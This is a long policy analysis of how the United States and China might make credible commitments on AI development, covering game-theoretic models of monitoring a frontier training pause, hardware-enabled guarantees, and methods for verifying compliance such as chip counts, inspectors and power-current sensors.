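It is hard to find a penalty large enough to make a promise of restraint credible. Sums that look enormous today may seem trivial to a country that AI has made far richer. American voters might not be very angry at a president who broke a promise to an adversary and gained from it, and other countries might no longer be able to punish the United States.

Patell and Guest therefore suggest combining several weaker measures. Regular diplomacy would give adversaries some evidence of whether American aims were changing. The government could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty and write respect for sovereignty into model specifications, which describe how a developer wants its AI to behave. Congress could demand more information about the Pentagon's most secret weapons programmes and a say before any first strike.

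Such laws would need careful wording to cover an AI-enabled first strike. A 2014 bill on war powers covered combat operations that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, and such a strike might meet neither condition. New rules for AI-derived weapons could also alarm adversaries, who might infer that the weapons were on the way.

Other measures would try to make trampling impossible, perhaps with AI systems that refuse to help with it or weapons that fire only after an enemy attack. But developers cannot yet make models refuse reliably, and an adversary would have to rule out secret systems as well as check the known ones. A model that refused to design weapons could still make scientific discoveries that people turned into weapons. Weapons that respond only to attack would have to make up much of the arsenal, and their sensors would have to resist deception by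 both sides. A ban on crossing a certain border is easier to build into a weapon, because enforcing it requires only the weapon's location.

Patell and Guest also consider automatic penalties. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a complaint of serious non-compliance would bring back UN sanctions unless the Security Council voted to continue the relief. A similar rule could disable important American assets after a first strike. Alternatively, the United States could keep many of its AI chips in another jurisdiction and use them remotely, and it would lose them if it broke its promise. Putting physical assets at risk in this way substitutes for trust in promises, but it has its own dangers. Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept such drastic measures today. The milder package is more realistic, but nobody has measured how much it would reassure Beijing.

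### Who makes the promise, and for how long?

A government cannot easily bind its successors. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, its agreement with Moscow to limit missile defences. Fearon, writing in Kreps and colleagues, says the withdrawal appears to have contributed to Russia's work on new ways to deliver nuclear weapons, including a long-range autonomous torpedo. An AI agreement might have to last through several elections in one country and a change of leader in the other, while the technology changed every few months.

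The promise must also bind companies. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* criticises the AI 2040 scenario, whose "Plan A" is a US-Chinese agreement with inspections and near-complete accounting of computing power. A US president who signed it would still need Congress for laws and money, the Senate for a formal treaty, and the courts to uphold restrictions on privately owned laboratories and data centres. China can direct its firms more easily, but Friedman doubts that it could offer independent audits or believable limits on the Communist Party's discretion. According to Friedman, AI 2040 itself puts the chance that the deal breaks down or loses much of its force in its first decade at about 48 percent.

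A company's progress can also frighten a rival state when the company's own government has no part in it. Patell and Guest cite research finding that when DeepMind built the Go-playing program AlphaGo, Chinese military analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. Washington would therefore have to show Beijing both that it can control American developers and that it would not use their best systems for the purposes it has renounced.

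### Who keeps the lead?

Even if the two sides believed each other's promises, they would still have to agree on who stays ahead. Friedman argues that Plan A makes a deal attractive to China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, which are the terms Washington is least likely to accept. A deal that preserved a large American lead would look to Beijing like containment. Inspectors can check whether a country is respecting a cap, but the two governments must still agree on how high the cap should be and who should benefit from it. Friedman writes that verification "cannot create a bargaining range", a set of terms that both sides prefer to no deal.

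This is a strong argument against treating an agreement as a purely technical problem, but it goes slightly too far. Fearon and Powell find that, because war wastes resources, there is always some division both sides would prefer to fighting. The same should hold for a race if both governments consider it dangerous and agree on who is likely to win. Verification can also make more terms acceptable, since a state can accept a smaller lead if it is confident of spotting a breakout in time. But verification will not help much if both governments expect to win, or if neither will give up first place on any terms.

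Concessions can themselves shift power. In 1939 Finland refused to give the Soviet Union some tiny islands near Leningrad, partly because it expected Stalin to use them to demand more. The two countries went to war, though both would have preferred to avoid it. Powell notes that states can avoid this problem if they can split concessions into pieces small enough that no single one changes the balance of power much. AI chip exports can be split this way, and the seller can halt later shipments. Handing over a trained model or an important algorithm gives the recipient the whole advantage at once, and the transfer cannot be reversed.

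### Small steps and repeated dealings

In the early 1960s, the psychologist Charles Osgood proposed that one superpower start with small concessions, announce them publicly, and make larger ones if the other reciprocated. Kydd (2000), in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation*, argues that this kind of reassurance works only if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks for mutual cooperation. The first step must then be risky enough to deter a state that plans to cheat, but not so risky that an honest but nervous state won't take it.

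Yoder and Haynes (2020), in *Signaling Under the Security Dilemma*, tested Kydd's model on 321 people, most of them undergraduates. Each player was secretly assigned to be either benign, earning most from mutual cooperation, or hostile, earning most from exploiting a partner. Pairs played two rounds, with first-round stakes ranging from one-fifth to twice those of the second. When each player had a one-in-three chance of being benign, the payoffs imply that first-round cooperation should reliably identify benign players if first-round stakes are between two-thirds and twice those of the second.

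Moderate first-round stakes worked best, as Kydd's theory predicts. But when initial trust was low, pairs of benign players still failed to cooperate in the second round 60 to 80 percent of the time, even at moderate stakes. The suitable range also narrows as trust falls. With the same payoffs and a one-in-ten chance that the other player is benign, it is only 20 to 25 percent of the second-round stakes. Governments that cannot quantify what AI is worth would struggle to set stakes within that range.

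Students playing for a dollar are an imperfect substitute for heads of state, and the players' types never changed during a game. The experiment also concerns uncertainty about motives. Small steps may show that today's leaders are trustworthy, but not what a later government would do with a decisive advantage.

Repeated dealings give a state another reason to keep its word. Suppose compliance is worth 3 in every period, while a state that cheats gets 4 once, then 2 in every later period because its rival responds. Compliance is then the better choice for any state that values a payoff next period more than half as much as the same payoff today. But if a single breakout settles the contest for good, the cheating state keeps getting 4, and cheating is the better choice however patient the state is. Fearon makes the same point with two gunslingers who would each like to shoot the other in the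 back. Future dealings can't deter either one, because the victim would not be alive to retaliate. Repetition is therefore most useful early on, while neither state can gain a decisive lead from one violation.

### Terms worth keeping

A rising state can also reduce the need for promises by sharing the sources of its strength. Fearon interprets the old European practice of "compensation" as an example. States that gained territory sometimes let others make matching gains, which gave the others less reason to attack. In the example at the start of this section, the weakening state would accept peace if it could still expect a third of the prize from fighting in the next period. For AI, this might mean sharing chips or model access, but that would also put dangerous technology in more hands and shrink the lead Washington wants to keep.

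Another approach is to make compliance profitable. In Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage suggests making access to the newest chips and large cloud services conditional on safety standards, with graded penalties and clear triggers for each. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe think companies might join a scheme that separates military from civilian AI if members could charge governments higher prices and outsiders lost access to lucrative markets. These incentives would help bind private developers as well as states, but they weaken once a country can make equally good chips itself or expects a breakout to be worth more than the market it would lose.

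Frelinger and Mueller (2026) instead propose making the AI sector more resilient, so that an attacker gains less by acting early (*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*). In the first example, the weakening state would accept peace without any promise if its expected gain from fighting fell from 0.4 to 0.19. It would still be losing ground, though, and might put its effort into racing.

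Friedman prefers to begin with narrow obligations, limited inspections and concessions that either side can reverse, backed by domestic laws that can survive a change of leadership. This order seems the most promising because neither side would lose much relative power under the early terms. A later government would have little reason to withdraw from a ban on helping terrorists build biological weapons, for instance. But a cap on frontier training affects which side leads in AI, so each new government would have to decide whether the cap still served its interests.

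## How much monitoring would make cheating unprofitable?

A government that cannot rely on its rival's promise can pay to check whether the rival is keeping it. The checks must make cheating less profitable on average than complying, which does not require catching every violation, and they must cost less than the agreement is worth. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) works out both conditions for a pause on frontier AI between a leading country and a follower. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, finds that fairly little monitoring can be enough at first, but the amount needed grows as the pause goes on.

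### How the game works

The two countries make their decisions in this order:

1. The leader proposes a monitoring level, m. This is the average number of findings a month that the monitoring would produce if one side were cheating. The follower accepts or refuses, and if it refuses, both race.
2. If the follower accepts, each country pays for the monitoring in advance, at a cost of η (eta) per unit of m.
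3. Each country either pauses or secretly advances, without knowing what the other has chosen.
4. If only one country cheats, a finding may reach the other in time. The compliant country then either restarts its own programme or keeps waiting.

A finding is in time if it arrives within the response window, w. For a cheating follower, Gan sets w equal to the time the follower needs to catch up with the paused leader, minus any time the leader needs to restart. At the start of the pause, w is 12 months.

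The payoffs are C for a mutual pause, T for a successful breakout, R for a race and S for waiting while the rival advances, as in the earlier table. Gan builds them from a few assumed values. Survival is worth 1 to each country and control over what follows is worth 4, which the two split equally unless one of them breaks out. The chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. This gives

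- C = 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 = 2.5
- T = 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 = 3.2
- R = 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 = 1.0
- S = 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6

Because T is greater than C, the game without monitoring is a prisoner's dilemma and both countries race. Monitoring can change this only if the threat to restart is believable. The threat is believable here because a country that discovers a breakout gets 1.0 if it restarts and 0.6 if it waits.

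### The least monitoring that deters

Findings arrive at random, so the chance that none arrives within w months is e^(−mw). In that case the cheater gets T, and otherwise it gets R. Compliance is at least as good as cheating when

C ≥ e^(−mw)T + (1 − e^(−mw))R.

The cost of monitoring does not appear because each country has already paid it. Subtracting R from both sides gives C − R ≥ e^(−mw)(T − R), and taking logarithms gives

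m ≥ ξ/w, where ξ = ln((T − R)/(C − R)).

ξ (xi) measures how tempting a breakout is. With Gan's payoffs it is ln(2.2/1.5), or about 0.383. Dividing by 12 months gives an m of about 0.032 per month, or one finding every 31 months on average. The chance of a finding within the 12-month window is then only 32 percent.

So little monitoring is enough because a cheater has more to lose than to gain. Relative to compliance, it gains 0.7 if its breakout succeeds and loses 1.5 if the rival discovers the breakout in time. Cheating therefore stops being profitable once the chance of timely discovery reaches 0.7/2.2, or 32 percent.

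But this also means an attempted breakout would succeed 68 percent of the time. This does no harm in the model, because neither country attempts one. A real government might worry more, because it could have misjudged its rival. If the rival valued a successful breakout at 4 instead of 3.2, deterrence would require a 50 percent chance of timely discovery, so monitoring designed for 32 percent would fail.

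A government might therefore want to limit the chance of a successful breakout directly. Gan shows that keeping this chance below β requires an m of at least ln(1/β)/w. For a 10 percent limit, m must be about 0.19, six times the amount needed to deter cheating.

### The most that both would pay for

Each country accepts the deal only if a mutual pause, after the cost of monitoring, is worth at least as much as a race. This requires C − ηm ≥ R, or

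m ≤ (C − R)/η.

Gan sets η at 27, so m can be at most 1.5/27, or about 0.056. A deal is possible at the start of the pause because deterrence then requires an m of only 0.032. Even that minimum costs each country 0.86, more than half of the 1.5 it gains from avoiding a race. Limiting a breakout's chance of success to 10 percent would cost about 5.2, which neither would pay. At the highest m they would pay for, the chance of catching a breakout in time is just under 49 percent.

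The two conditions can both hold only if the response window w is at least ξη/(C − R), which is 6.9 months in this example. If the window is shorter, the drawbacks of enough monitoring to deter a breakout outweigh the benefits of the pause.

### Why the agreement has a clock

In Gan's example, the follower starts six months behind but needs 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. At first, 81 percent of the follower's progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. As the gap narrows, the follower has less left to learn and must rely more on its own slower research. If that research moves at a constant speed a, and learning from the leader closes a share δ of the remaining gap each month, the follower closes an initial gap G in ln(1 + δG/a)/δ months.

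During the pause both countries stop improving their models but keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that four times the compute makes research twice as fast, so research capacity doubles every year. A follower that cheats later starts from the same place but moves faster. The response window shrinks, and the monitoring needed to deter a breakout rises:

| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Findings a month needed to deter | Value of the pause after paying for monitoring |
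|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.044 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

The window falls to 6.9 months at month 18.9, and after that cooperation fails. Inspectors could still deter a breakout at month 24, but each country would then get 0.70 from the pause and 1.0 from a race, so neither would agree to pay the inspectors.

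The gap between the two countries' models does not change during this time. In Powell's account of preventive war, a state can see its rival growing stronger. Here, a government that judged its safety by its lead would not notice that it had lost more than five months in which to react. A fixed inspection standard could mislead it in the same way. A promise to detect any breakout within ten months would be good enough on the first day, but a follower that cheated a year later would catch up in 8.6 months.

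*Plan A*, a follow-up post on further work, reports a related objection to the Plan A scenario from the researcher Tom Davidson: chips that accumulate under a deal are "dry tinder" if it breaks down. In Gan's model, the clock runs only because compute grows, so an agreement that also stopped the growth in chips would stop the clock. That would be a much bigger sacrifice than a pause on training, because companies also could not add chips to serve their customers.

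### What moves the date

Gan changes several of the assumptions one at a time, each time keeping the rest of the example and a planned pause of 36 months:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
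| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both sides do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would get 55 percent of control in a race | 10.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Cheaper monitoring helps most. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation holds until month 31.8. By then, so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before a cheater could catch up. If monitoring costs twice as much, there is no agreement even on the first day.

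Matched safety research makes the pause itself safer. In Gan's simulation of a 36-month pause, a follower that does as much safety research as the leader lowers the risk of catastrophe by 32 percent. When Gan applies that cut to the game's assumed 10 percent risk, the risk falls to 6.8 percent and C rises from 2.5 to 2.6. A breakout is then less tempting relative to compliance, and both countries will pay more to protect the pause. Together these effects reduce the shortest workable window from 6.9 to 5.4 months. The benefit remains if checking the safety research adds less than 27 percent to the cost of monitoring.

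That check may be difficult. In *How to pace the US frontier*, AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind Plan A, expects most research to mix safety and capabilities work, which an outsider would struggle to separate. The group therefore suggests that American companies publish nearly all the code and results from their required safety research, so that none gains a private advantage. Between rival states, this could have a drawback that Gan's model leaves out. If the leader's safety research also contained ideas for better models, publishing it would help the follower close the gap while both were complying.

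The response window is also shorter when the rivals are more alike. A follower that is six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. No agreement is possible at the original monitoring cost, but one could begin at half that cost.

If the two states are also level in capability, a cheater moves ahead at once, and how long cooperation can last depends on how big a lead the cheater needs for a decisive advantage. No agreement can start if six months of full-speed progress is enough, but if it takes 12 months, cooperation can last until month 12.4. A government that believes even a short lead would be decisive therefore has little use for this kind of agreement, however much it fears a catastrophe.

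### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan acknowledges that no evidence guides the values of survival and control, and describes the dates as conditional on the chosen inputs. The dates are very sensitive to those inputs. If T were 3.93 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, cooperation would be impossible from the first day.

The assumed risks matter just as much. Gan's simulation of AI development, which uses example numbers from the AI Futures Project, gives an 80 percent chance of catastrophe in a race and 2.3 percent with a 36-month mutual pause. If governments believed those figures, a leader that caught the follower breaking out early in the pause would rather keep waiting than join the race. Its threat to restart would therefore not be believable, and no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After 6.1 months of safety research, a race would be safe enough to make the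 threat believable, and cooperation could hold from then until month 10.4. In a milder version, a race carries a 28 percent risk of catastrophe. The threat is then believable immediately, but avoiding a race is worth so much less that cooperation ends after 0.1 months.

Drawing level with a paused leader may also not be decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader, but the leader restarts at month 36 and still reaches the final stage first, at month 39.6. The game therefore describes a contest in which a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for instance because a country could use it to coerce others. If only finishing first counted, the follower's breakout would fail even without monitoring.

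#### False alarms

Every finding in the game is true, and both countries know it. In earlier inspection games, many inspired by Cold War arms control, the inspector's findings were less reliable. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a class of these games in which the inspector can raise a false alarm or miss a violation. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) cites work on both kinds of error and on how quickly the inspector detects a violation.

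Gan's game already includes missed violations, and its payoffs give a rough estimate of the effect of false alarms. If there were a 10 percent chance that a false alarm would turn an honest pause into a race, compliance would be worth less, so the chance of catching a cheater in time would have to rise from 32 to 39 percent. The gain that must outweigh the burden of monitoring would also shrink, from 1.5 to 1.35. With the other numbers unchanged, cooperation would end around month 8.

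A country that receives an uncertain finding of cheating also has to decide whether to restart. If it restarts when its rival was innocent, it loses 1.5 by starting an unnecessary race. If it waits when its rival was cheating, it loses 0.4. It should therefore restart only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival is cheating. Ambiguous evidence would often lead to no response, and a rival that knew this would worry less about leaving such evidence.

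#### Hidden sites

Whether inspectors could produce even one finding every 31 months depends on what the cheater is hiding. In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) estimate that satellites and other methods can find most sites with computing power equal to about 10,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, if the owners don't try to hide them. Such a site draws about 10 megawatts and needs unusually large cooling equipment for its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or supermarket. If a state deliberately hides its chips, they cannot rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

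In Gan's game, a follower that cheats runs its whole national programme at full speed. A real cheater would probably use a smaller site, which would be harder to find but would catch up more slowly. This could strengthen or weaken deterrence, because the penalty for being caught in the game is the same whatever the size of the secret project.

That cost might also change during the pause. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for dangerous capabilities, so a violation could fit into ever smaller buildings. But they also expect that inspectors could track new chips from the factory, and would then need to search for hidden chips mostly at the start of the agreement. Better algorithms would make Gan's clock run faster, while chip tracking would slow it down.

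#### Racing is still possible

Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses, not the danger that inspections expose military or commercial secrets. Even without that danger, monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. If one country expects the other to cheat, pausing gives it R if monitoring detects the cheating in time and S if it does not, which is worse on average than racing. Mutual racing therefore remains an equilibrium at any level of monitoring that the countries have the resources for.

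Enough monitoring thus turns the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. The formula from the earlier section gives how confident each country must be that the other will comply. At the lowest m that deters cheating, a country whose rival complies does equally well by cheating or complying, so it would pause only if it were certain that its rival would too. Raising m from 0.032 to 0.04 lowers the required confidence to about 64 percent. Rivals that distrust each other would therefore need more monitoring than Gan's minimum, which would leave them with less of the gain.

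### Which agreement gives a cheater the smallest head start?

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, also ask when cheating stops being worth it, but they focus on how far ahead the cheater gets before the other side reacts. They propose attaching a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor could prove to outsiders what the chip had computed or prevent it from running forbidden programs.

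In their model, mutual compliance is worth 1 and winning a race is worth v, while losing the race and suffering a catastrophe are both worth 0. If one country cheats, the other eventually finds out and a race follows, with a probability d of catastrophe. If there is no catastrophe, the first cheater wins with probability q. Compliance is the better choice when

v(1 − d)q < 1.

Aarne and Petrie consider an example in which v is 1.5 and d is 10 percent. With no head start, q is one half, so cheating is worth 0.675. Cheating is profitable only if q, the cheater's chance of winning, is above 74 percent. As in Gan's game, cheating can be unprofitable even when it would probably succeed.

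This also depends on the prize for winning being modest. If winning is worth twice as much as compliance, the limit falls from 74 to 56 percent, and a small head start would be enough to break the agreement. Aarne and Petrie also accept that treating defeat by a rival as no better than a catastrophe is unrealistic. A state that would rather lose to a human rival than to an AI has less to fear from a race, which makes cheating somewhat more attractive.

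Aarne and Petrie use the model to compare agreements in which chips only report what they are doing with agreements in which chips enforce shared rules that no country can change alone. They conclude that the first kind, based on verification, would probably be more stable because it gives the first cheater a smaller head start. Enforcement stops a government from simply deciding to break the agreement, but a country that secretly finds a way around the restrictions can use its chips freely while its rival may need a long time to unlock its own. If the chips only report, the rival can abandon the agreement as soon as it detects the cheating.

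Gan's results support this reasoning and show roughly how much it matters. Time spent unlocking chips is part of the leader's restart time, and in the example a two-month restart ends cooperation eight months earlier. A government that negotiates only over inspections could therefore lose much of their benefit by accepting controls it cannot remove quickly.

However, an agreement that is easy to leave can collapse quickly. Both countries would still have large numbers of unrestricted chips, and after one violation they could use all of them for the most dangerous kinds of training. Enforced rules would be more stable if a cheater could gain a decisive advantage within hours, before its rival could respond. Aarne and Petrie did not find such a rapid advantage plausible in 2025. Enforced rules would also make it harder for a later government to leave suddenly.

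Both models also treat the response as all or nothing, although a state could answer a refused inspection or a small violation with something milder than a race. Aarne and Petrie suggest that an offender could temporarily accept more intrusive inspections to rebuild trust. This would reduce the damage from a false alarm, but it might not be enough after a serious violation, because a country that found one secret data centre would have good reason to suspect others.

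## What can each side inspect without exposing its secrets?

Gan's example fails once monitoring becomes too expensive, but cost seldom stops states from letting inspectors in. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, treat the cost of inspections as negligible next to the cost of arming. They think the obstacle is what inspectors learn beyond whether a state is complying. An inspector who enters a base to look for banned missiles also sees how well the base is defended. A deal therefore needs enough openness to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the deal.

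### A floor and a ceiling

Coe and Vaynman model one state that may secretly arm and another that can offer it a deal, attack it or arm in response. A simplified version fits the payoffs used earlier, where C is the value of mutual restraint, T of a successful breakout and R of a race. Let d be the chance that monitoring exposes a cheat in time. Monitoring deters cheating if

d ≥ (T − C)/(T − R),

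which came to 32 percent with Gan's numbers. But inspections also help the inspecting state if it abandons the deal. Suppose they raise its payoff from a race from R to R + sd, where s measures how useful the inspectors' other discoveries are. The inspecting state will keep to the deal only if this is no more than C, so

d ≤ (C − R)/s.

If s is 3, the ceiling is 50 percent, and any level of monitoring between 32 and 50 percent will support a deal. If s is 6, the ceiling falls to 25 percent and no level of monitoring will support a deal, although both states would still prefer one to a race.

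If inspectors learned nothing except whether a state was cheating, the state could allow any amount of access without exposing its secrets. Coe and Vaynman prove that a deal would then always be possible, even if cheating could quickly bring a decisive advantage, because the state could allow more access until its rival was satisfied. So distrust alone does not explain why states rarely limit their weapons. The proof assumes that enough access makes detection certain, which is plausible for a missile factory but less so for an algorithm that a few people could develop on hidden chips.

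Sometimes satellites and spies are enough to raise d above the floor, so the states need no inspections and the ceiling does not matter. The naval treaties of the 1920s and 1930s did without inspectors because battleships took years to build in open shipyards. Limits on armies and air forces would have required inspections. Britain refused these, partly because visitors would have discovered what the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard", meaning its low stocks of war material.

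In Coe and Vaynman's most striking case, Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors. The office that had concealed the weapons also guarded Saddam Hussein, and his palaces were large enough to hide a weapons programme. The CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams while Washington was trying to help Saddam's opponents overthrow him. American officials took his refusals as evidence of weapons, and the United States invaded in 2003. Coe and Vaynman think intrusive inspections could have settled the matter, as the Iraq Survey Group later did at modest cost. But that group worked after the invasion, when Saddam could no longer refuse it entry.

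The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles shows that better inspection design can ease the problem. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then concluded that it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its most sensitive plants. Negotiators later narrowed access to production sites and adopted a sensor that showed whether a missile leaving a factory was a banned type, without revealing the design of other missiles made there.

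The arms races in these cases account for about 40 percent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but there are too few cases to show how often secrecy was the decisive obstacle. Soviet leaders, for instance, accepted inspections partly because they had decided that their generals were hiding incompetence rather than strength. According to New Books Network's summary of *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), Vaynman argues that domestic political uncertainty, such as a change of leader, can also make arms control possible.

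### What an AI inspection could reveal

An inspector can't take a missile home, but one with access to an AI model's weights could copy the whole model. The weights are a file of numbers, produced by training, that determine what the model does. The algorithms and training data would help a rival build its own model. Records of what a model was asked to do could reveal military plans or hacking operations.

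An inspection could also reveal the building's layout and power supply, which would interest anyone planning an attack. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) warn in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* that inspectors could learn about weaknesses in the hardware and about the security systems that protect it.

Rival states can tolerate some disclosure. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) point out in *Verifying International Agreements on AI* that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, despite the risk of attack. They consider a list of data centres much less sensitive than an account of what the computers in them are doing.

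Coe and Vaynman expect the trade-off between inspection and secrecy to be worst where the activity being limited is small, resembles civilian work or shares a site with other secrets. Large AI data centres are hard to hide, and letting inspectors count the chips inside should be fairly safe for the host. Letting them find out what the chips compute is not safe, because the chips that might run a banned training job also hold valuable weights and serve ordinary customers.

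Baker and colleagues say inspectors need to confirm four things: that the declared computing took place as described, that it followed the rules, that the declared data centres did nothing else, and that no large data centres went undeclared. A state that wants to cheat will exploit the weakest check, so monitoring known sites well achieves little if hidden ones are easy to build.

### The main methods

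| Method | What it can detect | What the host exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and outside power data | Large data centres | Location and approximate size | Available, but can miss small or hidden sites |
| Chip counts | Missing or diverted chips | Number, type and location of chips | Manual counts could start now |
| On-site inspectors | Tampering, moved equipment, hidden rooms | Layout and security arrangements, perhaps more | Available if the host agrees |
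| Network monitoring | Work that differs from the declaration | Samples of the data that chips exchange | Mostly designs |
| Hardware attestation | Which code and data a chip used | In principle, little more than a verdict | Features exist but are not secure enough |
| Checks on training records | False accounts of how a model was made | Weights, code and data, inside a guarded facility | Research stage |
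| Whistleblowers and intelligence | Potentially any violation | Whatever staff or spies can reveal | Available, with uncertain reliability |

A host state cannot refuse satellite surveillance, but Koopmanschap and Barten found that a determined state could still hide a substantial site. Baker and colleagues therefore treat satellite images only as a supplement.

Sensors inside the building can pick up much more. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a probe to the power supply of a single Nvidia chip and trained software to recognize the current when the chip was idle or running a finished model, and to flag anything else. The software caught all 188 bursts of training hidden among ordinary use, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. The probe measures only current, so the host does not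 have to hand over its weights or code.

The result is promising, but Kimpson used one chip and a very small model, and did not test the detector against an operator who adapted to it. If the recordings of permitted work are corrupt, the monitor can miss hidden training without giving any sign of trouble. At the same false-alarm rate, 10,000 separately monitored chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour, so inspectors would have to look for patterns across many chips.

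#### Counting chips and admitting inspectors

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because few companies make advanced chips and a state could spread a training run over many sites. Inspectors could begin by counting chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. With future chips, inspectors might verify each chip's rough location remotely by timing its responses to signals from servers in known places. The chips would need to keep their identification keys secret.

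The most demanding scheme is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), drafted by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ calculations and require approval and monitoring for smaller runs above 10²². Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit. The agreement would also require any cluster of more than 16 H100s, or equivalent chips, to be kept at a monitored site.

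Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information, but they think inspectors would at first need continuing physical access to the chips. The United States and China would also each run their own verification effort, and the agreement's technical body would give both countries all its information, unfiltered.

This arrangement addresses the fear that a biased agency might conceal a violation. But it gives up the main advantage of a neutral inspector, which is that such an inspector could report only whether a state was complying. Coe and Vaynman think a neutral inspector could in principle avoid the trade-off if both sides trusted it and neither could infiltrate it. The CIA used inspection teams in Iraq, so Beijing would have good reason to doubt that the inspector would be safe from infiltration.

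#### Checking what the chips do

Network taps would copy a random sample of the data that chips exchange, so that separate computers could compare it with the declared work. Baker and colleagues note that the host would have to leave this traffic unencrypted or share the key, either of which could weaken its security. The taps would have access to all the traffic only if manufacturers redesigned equipment very close to the chips. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway that both sides could trust, but the design is still schematic.

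Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder option that exposes less. A group of, say, 128 chips would have fast internal connections but only a slow connection to anything outside. The slow connection could carry text to users, but it would keep the group from contributing efficiently to a large training run. Inspectors would need access to the building, but not to any code. This method cannot show whether a permitted model is doing something forbidden.

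With hardware attestation, a chip signs a record of the code and data it used. A related feature, confidential computing, lets two parties run an agreed test on secret data and see only the result. The UK AI Security Institute has tried it in a pilot with Anthropic. If it worked reliably, inspectors could learn a lot about compliance without learning much else.

The chips are not yet secure enough. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report that counted 55 vulnerabilities in 2024 in such features from Intel and its competitor AMD. Rivals would also have to trust chips that the other side, or its ally, may have designed or made. If the flaws are in the hardware, engineers may have to replace the chips, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost about $120 billion. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites an assessment that chips cannot yet verify work in detail unless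 someone looks directly at the customer's code or data.

Inspectors can also check training records. A developer saves copies of a model at intervals during training, and inspectors rerun randomly chosen stretches to see whether they get nearly the same result. This requires the weights, code and data, so Baker and colleagues suggest using a guarded facility where the inspecting side supplies and secures the computers and the host ensures that only a short verdict leaves. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes this kind of replay as requiring little computation, but the results are statistical evidence rather than proof. Zero-knowledge proofs, which show mathematically that a calculation is correct without revealing the secrets behind it, would give a firmer guarantee but take a lot of computation to produce.

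#### People who might talk

Large AI projects employ many people who could reveal a violation. OpenAI named 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google named 1,254 to the first Gemini models. Inspectors could meet staff regularly in private and ask only about compliance, which would protect most trade secrets. Baker and colleagues think such interviews could start quickly, but a state could confine the forbidden work to a small, loyal and closely watched team. As AI takes over more of the research, fewer people will need to know about it. Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other state's permission, though that state may see this as an attack.

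#### Access now or technology later

Baker and colleagues find a plausible answer to every obstacle they identify, but expect that states could evade the technical methods until engineers make much more progress. Scher and Thiergart similarly estimate that most methods need years of research, and stress that physical access can often make up for missing technology.

The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published Harack, Trager and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), describes an ideal scheme as one that demonstrates compliance while keeping both sides' most important secrets secure. The methods closest to that ideal are the least ready, which worsens the trade-off between verification and secrecy for any agreement that states want soon. A government that needed assurance this year would have to rely mostly on inspectors, informants and spies.

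### Why the equipment itself worries the host

If China let American-made sensors into its largest data centres, both governments would have to trust the same equipment. Chinese engineers would want to know what else the sensors could do. The devices would sit close to valuable information and might record more than the treaty allows, or contain a hidden function for sabotage. The Americans would worry that China, with the devices in its own buildings, might alter them to conceal a violation.

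Baker and colleagues suggest simple, identical designs that both sides examine and perhaps develop together. Each side would watch the devices being made and take a random sample apart. The host could keep the devices off the internet and limit how much information leaves the site. These precautions resemble those at the missile factory, where both sides could accept a sensor because it revealed only one narrow fact.

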